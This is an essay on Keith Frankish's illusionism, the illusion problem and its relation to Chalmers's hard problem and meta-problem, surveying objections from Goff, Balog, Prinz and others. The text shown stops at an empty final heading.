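# Keith Frankish's illusion problem and the hard problem of consciousness

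## The hard problem and the question Frankish puts in its place

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why and how physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. David Chalmers gave the problem its classic statement in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Keith Frankish proposed that researchers replace it with the illusion problem, which is to explain why people judge so firmly that their experiences have felt qualities, such as the hurtfulness of pain, if no experience really has them. The proposal is part of a wider view, illusionism, which few philosophers hold and many dismiss out of hand. Chalmers thinks illusionism is false, but he has more sympathy with it than with most other versions of materialism, the doctrine that the mind is wholly physical.

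### Pain and the hard problem

The word "consciousness" covers many things, and Chalmers thinks science knows how to approach most of them. These include the abilities to discriminate and react to stimuli, focus attention, deliberately control behaviour and report one's own mental states. Explaining these abilities poses what he calls the easy problems. They are easy only by comparison, and he guessed that the details would take a century or two. Each concerns a function, meaning a causal role in producing behaviour, and explaining a function only requires finding the mechanism that performs it.

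When a woman puts her hand on a hot stove, her nerve endings detect the damage, her arm jerks back, she attends to the burn, she says that it hurts, and she is careful around stoves afterwards. A scientist could explain each of these by finding the mechanism behind it. But the burn also hurts, and the hard problem is to explain why the detecting, withdrawing and reporting don't go on "in the dark", as Chalmers puts it, with no feeling at all.

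Chalmers defends the contrast between the easy problems and the hard problem by comparing experience with genes. If someone accepts that DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, they have misunderstood the word, since being a gene is just storing and passing on that information. Someone who has heard a full account of how nerves respond to a burn and how people come to report pain, and still asks why the burn hurt, does not seem to be making the same kind of mistake.

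Philosophers call the hurtfulness of the burn a phenomenal property, or a quale (plural "qualia"). Phenomenal properties are the felt qualities that people take their experiences to have, such as the way red looks or the smell of mothballs. A state that has them is phenomenally conscious, which means, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, that there is something it is like to be in it. Frankish notes that philosophers have described these properties as simple, ineffable (beyond description), intrinsic (belonging to the experience itself, whatever its causes and effects), private and immediately apprehended, which would make them strange things to find in a brain. He has since changed his mind about which feature matters most. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) puts irreducible subjectivity at the core, meaning that only the person who has the experience has access to the property,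 and that no functional account could capture it.

The zombie thought experiment illustrates the gap between function and feeling. A zombie is an imagined physical and functional duplicate of a person that has no phenomenal consciousness. The burnt woman's zombie twin snatches her hand away, swears, runs the cold tap and insists that she is in agony, because the same neurons fire in the same order, but she feels no pain. If such a creature is merely possible, then the facts about mechanisms do not by themselves settle whether anything hurts. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, counts the thought that a duplicate might lack consciousness among the central intuitions that make consciousness seem especially puzzling.

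### Three responses to an anomaly

Frankish approaches the problem through an analogy with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. Suppose investigators encounter an apparent case that established science seems unable to explain. They could accept the power as real and revise physics to accommodate it, perhaps by positing psychic forces. They could accept that people move things with their minds but argue that a known force, such as electromagnetism, is responsible. Or they could deny that anyone moves anything by thought and look for the trick. The article's epigraph comes from the magician James Randi, who allowed that Uri Geller might be bending spoons by divine means but said that, if so, "you're doing it the hard way".

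The same choice arises for phenomenal properties. Radical realists accept that experiences have these properties and think that explaining them will take new science or new metaphysics. Frankish counts dualists, who hold that the mind is something over and above the physical, among the radicals, along with theorists who appeal to new physics. Conservative realists also accept phenomenal properties, but expect present-day cognitive science, or a modest extension of it, to explain them. Most physicalist theories of consciousness take this conservative position. Both groups face the hard problem because they agree that felt qualities are real and need explaining.

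Illusionists think that no experience has phenomenal properties, but that introspection, the capacity by which people attend to their own mental states, represents experiences as having them. They agree with the radicals that such properties would be anomalous, and with the conservatives that science should be left as it is. They still have to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties.

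Frankish's comparison with psychokinesis lays out the options without favouring any of them. Most people already suspect that apparent psychokinesis is a trick, but almost nobody thinks this about the painfulness of a burn. Frankish therefore needs separate arguments for illusionism, and he offers several.

### The illusion problem

Frankish introduces the illusion problem as that of explaining why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties. Towards the end of the article he states it more fully, as the problem of explaining "how the illusion of phenomenality arises and why it is ...". The added clause means that an explanation must account for how real and vivid the hurtfulness of pain seems, and for why this impression survives argument, which takes considerably more than showing how people might come to hold a mistaken theory of pain. Just as a person who has measured the lines in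 a visual illusion still sees one as longer, a convinced illusionist who burns a hand is still strongly disposed to judge that the burn has a raw, hurtful feel.

An explanation of how introspection creates the illusion also cannot appeal to phenomenally conscious states, because the hard problem would then arise again for those states. So "seeming" cannot mean a second layer of feeling. In the interview *Illusionism and Its Place in Contemporary Philosophy of Mind* (Frankish and Sklutová, 2022), Frankish says that to be under the illusion of perceiving something is to undergo all the psychological effects that perceiving it would cause, including beliefs, emotions, memories and associations, all of them functional and non-phenomenal. The illusion of hurtfulness, then, consists in reacting in every way as if one were aware of real hurtfulness.

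Frankish's question is therefore about functions: what in the woman's brain leads her to judge that the burn has a hurtful quality beyond the damage and the alarm, and what makes her so sure of it? Chalmers counts explaining judgments and reports among the easy problems, so a mechanism would answer the question in full. Frankish calls the illusion problem "not easy but not impossibly hard either".

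Frankish leaves the form of the mechanism open. Introspection might directly produce dispositions to judge, or it might first produce something more like a perception of one's sensory states, on which the judgements then rest. In *Not Disillusioned*, a reply to his commentators, Frankish (2016) admits that the word "illusion" had two meanings here. It can refer to a simplified inner picture of the brain's own activity, which may be useful and no more faulty than the icons on a computer desktop, or to the mistaken judgement that one is acquainted with an inner world of intrinsic felt qualities. He thinks "caricature" may be the better word for the picture, and that the judgement should be called an illusion.

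### Quasi-phenomenal properties and the Penrose triangle

If the burn has no phenomenal hurtfulness, introspection must still be responding to something when it represents the burn as hurtful. Frankish calls this a quasi-phenomenal property, which is a physical, non-phenomenal property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically triggers the introspective representation of phenomenal redness.

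Frankish illustrates the idea with a comparison from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of three straight bars that appear to join at right angles into a closed triangle. Each corner looks possible, but no three-dimensional object could have the whole shape. Richard Gregory made a solid object that looks like a Penrose triangle from exactly one angle and like an ungainly construction from most others. Humphrey calls this object the Gregundrum. He proposes that the brain makes something similar, a neural state that creates an illusion of phenomenal feeling when its owner introspects but looks unremarkable from every other perspective.

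In this comparison, the impossible triangle stands for phenomenal hurtfulness, the Gregundrum stands for the quasi-phenomenal property, and the one angle from which the Gregundrum looks impossible stands for introspection. An engineer could describe the Gregundrum completely without mentioning impossible shapes, and could then explain why it looks like one from that angle. Illusionists hope to explain the burn in the same way.

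The example also shows how a concept can be badly wrong about its object and still be useful. Plenty of ungainly objects resemble a Gregundrum without producing the illusion, and Frankish points out that the best way to identify those that do produce it is to look and see whether a Penrose triangle appears. We can thus use the visual concept to track a real class of objects by misdescribing them. Quasi-phenomenal properties may likewise be a physical jumble with little in common except the reaction they provoke.

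The analogy is limited because people can walk round the Gregundrum to see how it works, but they can't inspect a pain in this way. The philosopher Derk Pereboom, whose work Frankish discusses, observes that people can check their eyesight by moving about or using instruments, but have no comparable way to check introspection. They can examine the brain from outside, but they find no hurtfulness there. Frankish takes its absence as a sign that introspection misrepresents. A radical realist will answer that we should expect that absence if hurtfulness is a property that only the person in pain can access.

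Gorbachev and Frankish (2025) report in *Illusionism and the distortion thesis* that illusionists also have no consensus on what the misrepresentation consists in. They describe eight patterns it might follow but do not argue for any one of them.

### Strong and weak illusionism

A philosopher might say that the burn really has a hurtful feel, that this feel is a physical property of the brain, and that people are mistaken only in thinking it ineffable or private. Frankish calls this view weak illusionism and says that "weak realism" would be an equally good name. His own view is strong illusionism, which holds that the hurtful feel is itself part of the illusion.

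Weak and strong illusionism are easy to confuse, since on both views introspection misrepresents physical properties of experience. But a theory that explains only why pain seems impossible to describe is weakly illusionist. It leaves the hurtfulness of pain as a real property and does not explain how the brain produces it. Nor does it address Frankish's question, which is about phenomenal properties as such. When Frankish writes "illusionism" without qualification, he always means the strong view.

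He had been working towards this distinction for some years. In *Qualia*, a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, Frankish (2007) named three kinds of qualia after soft drinks. Classic qualia are intrinsic, ineffable and subjective. Diet qualia are supposed to be what is left when a physicalist removes those troublesome features and keeps the feel. Zero qualia are what he now calls quasi-phenomenal properties. He wrote that he understood classic and zero qualia but suspected that "diet qualia" had no distinctive content, and Frankish (2012) argued the point at length in *Quining diet qualia*. If he is right, weak illusionism is unstable, and its defenders must either accept classic qualia or accept his view.

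### What Frankish does not deny

Frankish uses "experience" in a functional sense, for the mental states that are the direct output of the sensory systems. The burnt woman has an experience in this sense. Frankish also accepts that she is in pain, in the sense of a complex reaction to harmful stimuli, made up of physiological, psychological and behavioural changes. He denies that she is in pain in the phenomenal sense, a simple subjective awfulness distinct from those reactions. He compares illusionists to Hippocrates, who denied that the "sacred disease" was a divine affliction but did not deny that people had epileptic seizures.

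The philosopher Galen Strawson is not reassured, because he argues that if there are no phenomenal properties, there is no suffering and nobody has ever caused anyone pain. He also argues that using the word "consciousness" for something else turns its meaning upside down. The Hippocrates comparison works only if hurtfulness is part of a theory about pain, as the gods were part of a theory about epilepsy, and not the pain itself. Frankish believes that it is part of a theory, while Strawson holds that hurtfulness is what the word "pain" originally meant. In the interview with Sklutová, Frankish says that children first take colours and other qualities to belong to objects in the world, and place them in the mind only later, when they notice, for instance, that they meet the same qualities in dreams.

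Frankish accepts that human beings are zombies in the technical sense, if that means creatures that lack only phenomenal consciousness. He rejects the usual picture of a zombie as a creature with no inner life. On his account, having an inner life like ours means having a kind of introspective self-awareness that creates the illusion of rich phenomenal feeling, and a functional duplicate of a human would have that too. He grants that illusionists can show how this could be true only by solving the illusion problem.

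### Where the proposal and its name came from

Frankish did not present the view as new. U. T. Place had called phenomenal properties "mythological" in 1956. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Daniel Dennett attacked the whole notion of qualia, and in a 1991 book he compared consciousness to the files and pointers on a computer screen, which let a user control the machine without showing how it works. In 1992, as Frankish notes, Georges Rey compared people who introspect to a child at the cinema who believes the cartoon characters are real. Pereboom argued more cautiously in 2011 that introspection may represent experiences as having qualitative natures they lack.

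Frankish gave these views a common name and their defenders a shared problem to work on. He preferred "illusionism" to "eliminativism", which suggests that belief in phenomenal consciousness is merely a theoretical error, and to "irrealism", because illusions are real and can have considerable power. His article led a 2016 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and was followed by nearly twenty responses, according to Blackmore's contribution, *Delusions of consciousness* (2016). Imprint Academic published the collection as a book in 2017. Humphrey, whom Frankish had claimed as an ally, disowned the label in his commentary as "bad politics" and offered "surrealist" instead. Frankish replied that he suspected Humphrey was still an illusionist at heart.

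Frankish had been calling the problem the "magic problem" until Chalmers, who is on the other side of the debate, suggested "illusion problem." Chalmers acknowledged this in a footnote ("Mea culpa") to the 2018 article in which he urged the field to work on a more neutral question, the meta-problem.

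## Why Frankish thinks the illusion problem should replace the hard problem

Frankish argues against radical realism, then against conservative realism, and then gives a direct reason to think that phenomenal properties are illusory. He wants to show that illusionism has enough in its favour for researchers to work on the illusion problem instead of the hard problem, though he does not claim that his case is conclusive.

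### The price of radical realism

Frankish starts from a rule most scientists accept, which is not to change a theory radically if a modest change will do. He thinks the rule applies especially strongly here because the pressure for radical change comes from introspection, a narrowly human source. Introspection might show people a part of reality that science cannot reach, but it might also give them a partial and distorted view of the same brain that neuroscientists study.

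Frankish also worries that non-physical feelings could not affect behavior. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, the burnt woman's neurons fully account for her movements, and a non-physical hurtfulness has no effect on them. This leads to epiphenomenalism, the view that feelings exist but have no effects. Yet the woman would say that she avoids the stove because of how the burn felt.

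In *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?* (2016), the philosopher Philip Goff replied that a belief can go beyond science without contradicting it. Someone who thinks the world is under 10,000 years old contradicts the evidence, whereas someone who believes in a God who never intervenes only goes beyond it. Goff thinks that belief in phenomenal properties, at worst, also goes beyond science. He also complains that Frankish assumes without argument that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause.

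Even if the assumption is true, Goff can respond with Russellian monism. Physics describes mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration, and neuroscience likewise describes a brain state by its causes, effects and ingredients. Neither discipline reveals what these things are apart from what they do. Suppose hunger always accompanies activity in a certain part of the hypothalamus. The feeling of hunger could then be the inner nature of that activity, and it would have all of the activity's effects.

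Frankish conceded that this view need not conflict with science, but objected that it explains nothing. Giving a brain state an inner nature yields no new prediction about what the brain will do, and nobody can compare their inner episodes with another person's or check their memory of earlier ones. He would fall back on Russellian monism only if every standard approach failed.

After this concession, the worry about causes still counts against dualism, but Frankish's only remaining objection to Russellian monism is his preference for the simpler and more explanatory theory. Goff does not think simplicity should settle the matter, because he takes introspection to be evidence for felt qualities, just as sight is evidence for tables. He suspects that Frankish distrusts introspection because he admires the success of science. But Galileo began mathematical physics by treating colours, tastes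 and smells as belonging to the soul rather than to matter. Goff argues that if physicists succeeded by leaving these qualities out, their success is no evidence that the qualities don't exist.

### What remains of a diet quale

Conservative realists avoid the worry about causes by identifying hurtfulness with a physical property. Most of them also deny that it is private, ineffable or intrinsic. That leaves them with diet qualia, a concept that Frankish thinks has no content of its own. If hurtfulness is just whatever disposes the woman to judge that her burn has a raw feel, it is a quasi-phenomenal property, which illusionists already accept. If it is something more, conservative realists must say what it is without restoring the features that made it seem impossible to explain.

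Frankish thinks existing physicalist theories support his view. According to higher-order perception theories, an experience is conscious because the brain perceives its own sensory states. He grants that a brain that does this might well judge its experiences to have an intrinsic quality. But this explains the judgement, and he thinks people take the theory to explain the quality itself only because they confuse the two.

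Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), tried to use examples to say what remains. He listed uncontroversial cases of conscious and non-conscious states, and defined phenomenal consciousness as the most obvious feature that the conscious ones share and the others lack. Frankish welcomed this as a neutral description of what everyone is trying to explain. But he said that because it is neutral, it does not meet his challenge. The obvious feature could be whatever disposes people to judge that they have phenomenal properties.

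The philosopher Katalin Balog, in *Illusionism’s discontent* (2016), defends a more robust conservative realism. She holds that felt qualities are physical but seem otherwise because of the peculiar concepts people use to think about them, an approach philosophers call the phenomenal concept strategy. When the woman attends to her burn and thinks "this feeling", her thought contains the pain and refers to it partly for that reason, whereas a thought about water contains no water. Because the woman grasps the pain by having it, no description of her nerves will seem to explain it, even if the pain is nothing but activity in her nervous system.

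Frankish doubts that containing a thing is enough to represent it, since iron filings in a mental representation would not make it represent iron. He also thinks Balog explains, at best, why people suppose pain could be non-physical, not how it could be physical. He says people might have the same kind of concept for a belief and feel no resistance to the idea that the belief is physical. The trouble must therefore come from what people take pain to be like, not just from the form of the concept. James Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?* (2016), agrees that no middle position is stable, so if physicalism is true, phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion. Unusually, Tartaglia accepts the illusion but rejects physicalism.

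A conservative realist can still decline to explain the connection. In *Against Illusionism* (2016), the philosopher Jesse Prinz defends identifying phenomenal qualities with physical or functional states. According to Frankish, Prinz holds that scientists infer such identities from correlations and partial explanations, and should not expect to deduce them. Frankish replies that an explanation is "too partial" if it omits phenomenality itself. But he admits that physicalists can resist his argument if they are content to leave the gap unexplained, so the argument is strongest against those who promise to close it.

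Frankish has not softened the argument since. In 2024 he restated it in terms of irreducible subjectivity, arguing that physicalists must either explain how a physical property could be accessible from only one point of view, or give up that feature and say how they differ from illusionists. Closer To Truth's *Frankish's Illusionism*, a summary he verified in September 2025, still presents weak illusionism as unstable.

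### From anomaly to illusion

Radical realists emphasise that the hurtfulness of pain resists physical explanation and that only the person in pain can detect it. Frankish's direct argument starts from these two points. When anything else has both features, he says, the simplest explanation is that it is illusory. The explanatory gap and the conceivability of zombies therefore support illusionism at least as well as they support dualism. He thinks the argument needs only one more premise, that people could be mistaken about having phenomenal properties, and that even a remote possibility of this is enough.

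He defends the premise by imagining a "representational zombie", a person who has phenomenal properties but no introspective representations of them. She could not notice the hurtfulness of her burn, remember it, report it or be upset by it. So hurtfulness can affect a person's thinking only if the brain represents it, and representations can be wrong. Realists who believe in acquaintance will deny that awareness of pain depends on representation. Frankish has a separate debunking argument based on the causes of people's beliefs about consciousness.

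In his reply to commentators, Frankish borrows another argument from Dennett. People often fail to notice that part of a picture keeps changing colour if something briefly masks the picture between changes. Frankish asks whether such a viewer's colour qualia were changing before she noticed. If they were, she can be wrong about her own phenomenal properties. If they were not, the qualia look like products of her judgements. If she cannot say, it is unclear what could settle the question. But a realist can accept that she was wrong, because missing a change in one's colour experience is a much smaller mistake than being wrong about having colour experience at all.

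Balog objects that a coherent hypothesis that fits the data can still be unbelievable. She argues that the hypothesis that the external world is an illusion also fits the data in a sense, and people rightly don't take it seriously. She considers belief in felt qualities at least as basic as belief in the external world, and would give up physicalism first. Frankish replies that there is abundant evidence that introspection is unreliable, and no reason for an evolved brain to represent its own states accurately if a distorted picture is more useful.

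Frankish's conclusion requires error to be more likely than the existence of a property that science cannot explain, not just remotely possible. Balog and Frankish weigh these possibilities very differently. In the interview with Sklutová, however, Frankish calls physicalism a working hypothesis and says he would treat consciousness as fundamental if the theoretical case were strong enough.

### What a solution has to supply

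Anyone who accepts these arguments still has to solve the illusion problem. One of Frankish's conditions, already described, is that the introspective states producing the illusion must not be phenomenally conscious themselves. Pereboom suggests that if the illusion also seems to have a feel, this could be a further illusion. Frankish agrees that the series of illusions need not go on forever, because states seem phenomenal only when people introspect them and people can introspect only so far. But he finds it puzzling that a representation of an experience should seem to feel like the experience.

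A solution must also explain how the brain represents properties that nothing has. People can think about water because they have had contact with water, but if illusionism is true, nobody has had contact with phenomenal hurtfulness. People can think about unicorns by combining ideas of real things, but the concept of hurtfulness does not seem to have parts. Frankish suggests two ways of dealing with this:

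- **Functional role.** The concept gets its content from its work in the mind: the sensory states that trigger it, the other concepts it connects with, and the reactions it prompts.
- **Hybrid concepts.** The woman has a general notion of a phenomenal property as something simple, intrinsic and immediately known. She can also recognise a certain type of sensory state when it occurs. Together these give her the concept "this kind of phenomenal property". Frankish compares her to a believer at a séance who speaks of "that kind of ectoplasm". The believer is responding to something real but has the wrong idea of what it is.

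Balog calls the functional-role proposal little more than hand-waving and presents a dilemma. If introspective concepts refer to felt qualities that nothing has, it is a miracle that they do. If they refer to nothing, they are "mental junk". She suspects that illusionism sounds plausible only because everyone is already acquainted with real felt qualities.

Frankish accepts the description "hand-waving", but says it is at least "in the direction of a coherent research programme". He suspects that phenomenal concepts have more structure than they appear to. People with pain asymbolia, for example, recognise their pains but no longer find them distressing, so the ordinary concept of pain may have an emotional component. This is some evidence that the concept has parts, but it does not show how a brain could represent a felt quality that has never existed.

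Goff raises a more basic difficulty. Some philosophers hold that thoughts are a form of phenomenal consciousness, and if they are right, nobody could have a false thought about phenomenal consciousness unless it existed. Goff finds this view persuasive but assumes it is false for the sake of argument. In the 2022 interview, Frankish answers that physicalists have many other theories of what gives thoughts their content. He prefers one like the philosopher Ruth Millikan's, which ties content to biological function.

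Illusionists must also explain why the illusion is so strong. Frankish suggests that evolution may have hardwired it, which would explain why it persists despite arguments against it, though he allows that meditation or hypnotic suggestion might partly dispel it. Another commentator, François Kammerer, thinks that people's difficulty in making sense of illusionism needs its own explanation.

### What the illusion might be for

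Frankish argues that although hurtfulness does not exist, representations of it do, and these can have effects such as making people careful around stoves. This is his answer to the worry that illusionists have the same problem with causation as dualists, since a property that does not exist cannot affect behaviour. He gives the example of Lucy, who finds King Lear's anguish heart-breaking although nobody on stage is in anguish. In 2016 he wrote loosely that the represented properties themselves have causal power, but when Rey objected, he agreed that only the representations do.

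Humphrey goes further and argues that the illusion evolved because it is useful. On his account, animals' evaluative reactions to stimuli have become internal to the brain. These reactions interact with incoming sensory signals to form complex feedback loops, which seem to have otherworldly qualities when the brain monitors them. This "magic show" gives a creature a new interest in its own existence and leads it to engage with its surroundings, onto which it projects these qualities. It also creates a sense of self and, in humans, a belief in an immaterial soul. He argues that creatures with these attitudes survived and reproduced better, and that natural selection then improved the show. Selection could do this because, in his theory, sensation and perception have separate mechanisms that respond to different evolutionary pressures.

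Frankish finds Humphrey's evolutionary account attractive, but an illusionist can reject it and still have a solution to the illusion problem. In the 2022 interview, Frankish says that the illusion may have no function at all. In his own sketch, social creatures start with an ability to monitor their reactions, which would help them tell one another how things had affected them and plan for good experiences. The belief in private mental qualities could be a side effect of that ability.

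### Is illusionism incoherent?

Many critics think that no theory could meet these conditions because the idea of illusory consciousness makes no sense. The philosopher John Searle wrote that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality", and Saul Kripke made a similar point. On this view, a drawing can look like a solid triangle without being one, but if it seems to a woman that she is in pain, then she is in pain.

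Frankish replies that this depends on what "seems" means. If it means having an introspective experience with the same painful feel, then seeming and being are trivially the same. But illusionists mean that the woman's introspective system represents her as having an experience with that feel, which it could do even if she didn't. Critics may insist that the representation must feel painful too, but illusionists deny this.

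A subtler objection is that a person who retreats from "there is a green patch" to "there seems to be a green patch" is already being as cautious as possible, and cannot retreat again to "there seems to seem to be a green patch". Frankish agrees that people normally accept sincere reports of experience without correction. But, following Dennett, he suggests that the speaker's authority may be like a storyteller's authority over a fiction, which does not come from accurate observation. He also accepts that an accurate and an inaccurate representation of a feel would be indistinguishable to the person who had them.

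This answers the charge of contradiction if someone can explain how introspection represents felt qualities that do not exist. The charge persists, and Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, argues against strong illusionism on a priori grounds.

Critics also object that an illusion needs an observer, who it seems would have to be conscious. Frankish agrees with Dennett that the brain contains no "Cartesian theatre", an inner stage with a spectator watching. The brain can use visual information about a stove without an inner spectator, so it should be able to use introspective information about a burn without one. Many unintelligent subsystems produce the reaction together. In the 2022 interview, Frankish adds that the person undergoes the illusion, not some system in her head, just as it is the person who walks and talks.

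The complaint that illusionists turn people into zombies depends on what it means for there to be "something it is like" to be a creature. Frankish distinguishes the phenomenal meaning from a functional one, in which an experience is like something for a creature if the creature represents it to itself. In the functional sense, there is something it is like to be a zombie. He adds that if we knew everything about our sensory states, their effects and our introspective access to them, we could not clearly imagine a creature that had all this but lacked an inner life like ours.

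Balog thinks this undermines Frankish's own case. If zombies are inconceivable to someone who knows all the functional facts, then those facts guarantee an inner life and conservative realism is viable after all. Frankish would also lose one of the anomalies his argument for illusion is based on. Frankish replied that he expects people to revise their idea of an inner life as they learn more, just as someone who learns how a conjuring trick works comes to see a series of manipulations instead of an apparent miracle. He was not analysing the present idea, which he agrees is not functional. This reply removes the inconsistency, but it makes his claim about zombies a prediction about what people will be able to imagine.

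### Prinz's dilemma

Prinz argues that illusionism either collapses into realism or introduces a puzzle like the hard problem. According to Frankish's summary, Prinz thinks that people learn words such as "pain" from examples, and that if the examples share a physical property, the word refers to that property and pain's felt quality is real. Frankish answers that people can learn a word from examples and still attach a description to it. He thinks the description attached to phenomenal words is so wrong that continuing to use them is misleading. Prinz and Frankish already disagree about whether the description is wrong, so neither can settle this by appealing to how people learn words.

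Prinz also asks what the seemings are. If they are phenomenal states, illusionists have not got rid of phenomenality, and if they are beliefs, they are too coarse to capture the detail of experience. Frankish thinks seemings could be detailed without being phenomenal. Sensory states carry fine-grained information, and introspection might use it by representing "the phenomenal property with this kind of content". He admits this is only a sketch.

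Prinz suggests that the illusion may be as hard to explain as consciousness and require very similar resources. Frankish replies that the more magical something seems, the easier it usually is to create the illusion of it than the real thing, so the difficulty of the hard problem is a reason to expect the illusion problem to be easier. But conjurors rely on audiences who already have experiences, and here experience is what needs explaining. Frankish has a better defence in his functional definition of illusion, which turns the illusion problem into a search for the mechanisms behind people's reactions.

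Opponents could challenge this by finding a reaction that no such mechanism can explain. In the 2022 interview, Frankish says the most promising way to attack his programme is to try to show that people's impression of having qualia cannot be explained without real qualia, though he knows of no such argument that seriously threatens it.

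## How Chalmers's meta-problem differs, and what attempts to solve it have found

Realists also have reason to ask why people believe in felt qualities. In 2018 Chalmers proposed a version of Frankish's question that realists and illusionists could both work on. This version, the meta-problem of consciousness, is to explain why people think consciousness poses a hard problem, without assuming that they are right or wrong.

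### What the meta-problem asks

A solution has to explain what Chalmers calls problem intuitions, which are dispositions to judge or say that consciousness is specially puzzling. Some people reach these judgements through philosophical argument, but he is mainly interested in the ones they make before any argument. He treats four kinds as central:

- Explanatory intuitions, that consciousness is hard to explain, or that an account of everything the brain does would leave it out.
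- Metaphysical intuitions, that consciousness is not physical or is somehow fundamental.
- Knowledge intuitions, that having an experience teaches a person something she could not learn otherwise. In a well-known thought experiment, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and finds out what red looks like only when she leaves it.
- Modal intuitions, about what is possible, such as that zombies could exist or that one person's green could be another's red.

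The burnt woman expresses a problem intuition if she says that no account of her nerves could explain her pain, but not if she says only "this hurts".

Chalmers wants the explanation to be topic-neutral, meaning that it must not mention consciousness or any equivalent notion, such as qualia or subjectivity. Otherwise a realist could say that people find consciousness puzzling because they have noticed that it is puzzling. That might be true, but scientists would then have to solve the hard problem in order to explain the judgement. Chalmers also describes the judgement in neutral terms. "My pain could not be physical" becomes something like "I have special first-person knowledge of something that is hard to explain in physical terms", a judgement that even a zombie might share.

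A topic-neutral explanation can succeed even if consciousness helps to produce the judgements. A description of the computations in a brain could explain a person's behaviour without mentioning the neurons that perform those computations. Consciousness might underlie the relevant processes in a similar way.

The meta-problem concerns judgements and reports, so Chalmers counts it among the easy problems, at least if physical and functional accounts can explain all human behaviour.

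| Problem | What it asks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | Why and how do physical processes in the brain give rise to phenomenal consciousness? | Phenomenal consciousness exists |
| Illusion problem | How does the illusion of phenomenal properties arise, and why is it so powerful? | No experience has phenomenal properties |
| Meta-problem | Why do people think that consciousness poses a hard problem? | Nothing about whether phenomenal consciousness exists |

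Chalmers says that the meta-problem subsumes the illusion problem, which adds the claim that consciousness is an illusion. Since few researchers accept that claim, he thinks the field should work on the meta-problem, which is neutral about it, and argue afterwards about what the answer implies. However, Frankish wants to know why the woman judges that her burn has a hurtful feel at all, while Chalmers's strict definition of the meta-problem covers only her further judgement that the feel is puzzling. A theory could explain the puzzlement and leave the first judgement unexplained.

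### Balog's carnations

Balog argues in *Disillusioned* that nobody can meet the demand for topic-neutrality. She imagines someone who hates bright red carnations but likes all others. When offered a bright red one, this person thinks "I don't want this carnation in my house". The thought doesn't mention colour, but an explanation of it must, or it will wrongly predict that the person would also refuse a pink carnation. Balog thinks that an explanation of problem intuitions must mention consciousness for the same reason.

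Balog's second example is a set of imaginary "yogi-concepts", which yogis use to pick out some of their own brain states directly, just by having them. Like the concept of pain, these concepts reveal nothing about the underlying mechanism. But the states have no felt quality, and Balog thinks the yogis would not find them puzzling. If so, a topic-neutral theory that explains why pain puzzles people will wrongly predict that these states puzzle the yogis too.

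One could explain the carnation-hater's refusal without the word "red" by citing the light the flowers reflect. Balog accepts that, in principle, scientists could likewise describe problem intuitions and their causes in neural terms. But she objects that they would then be explaining events in neurons, whereas Chalmers promised to explain judgements described in everyday language. The yogi example depends on her guess about how the yogis would react. An illusionist can reply that yogis who matched people in every functional respect, including how they thought about their own states, would be just as puzzled.

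### A robot that sees a red square

Chalmers goes through about a dozen proposed solutions and combines several into the one he finds most promising. He asks, as an engineer might, how a well-designed robot would represent the world and itself.

Suppose the robot is looking at a red square. Its surface reflects light in a complicated way, but the robot's visual system has no access to the physics and mainly needs to register which objects are alike. An efficient design would use one scale from red to green, another from blue to yellow and a third for brightness. Because the robot represents colour separately from physical dimensions such as size and position, red will seem to the robot like a simple quality that can't be reduced to anything physical. The robot can represent the square as having this quality even if nothing has it.

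The robot also needs to keep track of its own states. A complex causal process connects it to the square, but it can't detect most of this process and has little use for the details. So it models itself as standing in one simple relation to the square, which is seeing it. Even if it is not sure that the square is there, it can still model itself as aware of a red square. It thus represents itself as standing in a simple relation to a simple quality, although the physical facts behind both the relation and the quality are complicated.

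Such a system would also treat its own states as things it just knows. If someone asks a computer why it says that a green object is present, it can answer that it is representing one. If they then ask why it thinks it is representing one, it may have no further reason to give, because it has no access to the mechanisms that put it in that state.

A realist can read all this as describing how real consciousness seems to the person who has it, and an illusionist can read it as describing the illusion. Chalmers admits that in some respects it is closer to a detailed statement of what needs explaining than to an explanation.

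The neuroscientist Michael Graziano had proposed a similar theory in 2013, in which the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, and awareness is what that model depicts. Chalmers thinks the model is more likely to be of perception or representation in general, and complains that Graziano does not explain why awareness seems non-physical. Graziano later argued that any working theory of consciousness almost certainly needs some element of illusionism, because the brain's models are never fully accurate.

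### Why beliefs do not seem mysterious

Chalmers tests each proposal by asking whether it would make beliefs seem as puzzling as experiences. Someone who believes that Canberra is in Australia can report the belief without inferring it or knowing how her brain stores it. Yet few people feel that beliefs could not be physical, as many do about pain.

The test counts against any theory that relies only on people's ignorance of their own mechanisms. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong compared consciousness to an illusion in which a woman seems headless because a sheet covers her head. He thought people similarly fail to notice that consciousness is a brain process, and take themselves to notice that it isn't one. Chalmers points out that when one person's head blocks the view of another's, the second person does not look headless, so Armstrong still has to explain why failing to notice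 something produces an illusion in the case of consciousness.

Chalmers's own account faces the same test. He suggests that belief might be easier to represent in terms of what it does, or that the strongest intuitions might arise only when a simple relation is combined with a simple quality, as in perception. But he thinks the most promising answer is that people have a sense of being acquainted with their experiences. An experience seems to be directly present and to reveal its whole nature, whereas a belief does not. He grants that this sense still needs to be explained, so for now his answer mostly names the difference between pains and beliefs.

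Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing Qualia*, suggest where it might come from. They treat the brain as a hierarchy of systems that make inferences from sensory input, and argue that it would come to represent some mid-level inferences as especially certain, even though these don't settle how things are in the outside world. A sophisticated creature notices this mismatch, represents the inferences as irreducibly special and becomes puzzled. A belief about Canberra is presumably not a mid-level inference, so the theory may pass the belief test. But it still has to explain why something that seems certain would also seem painful.

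### Why illusionism is so hard to accept

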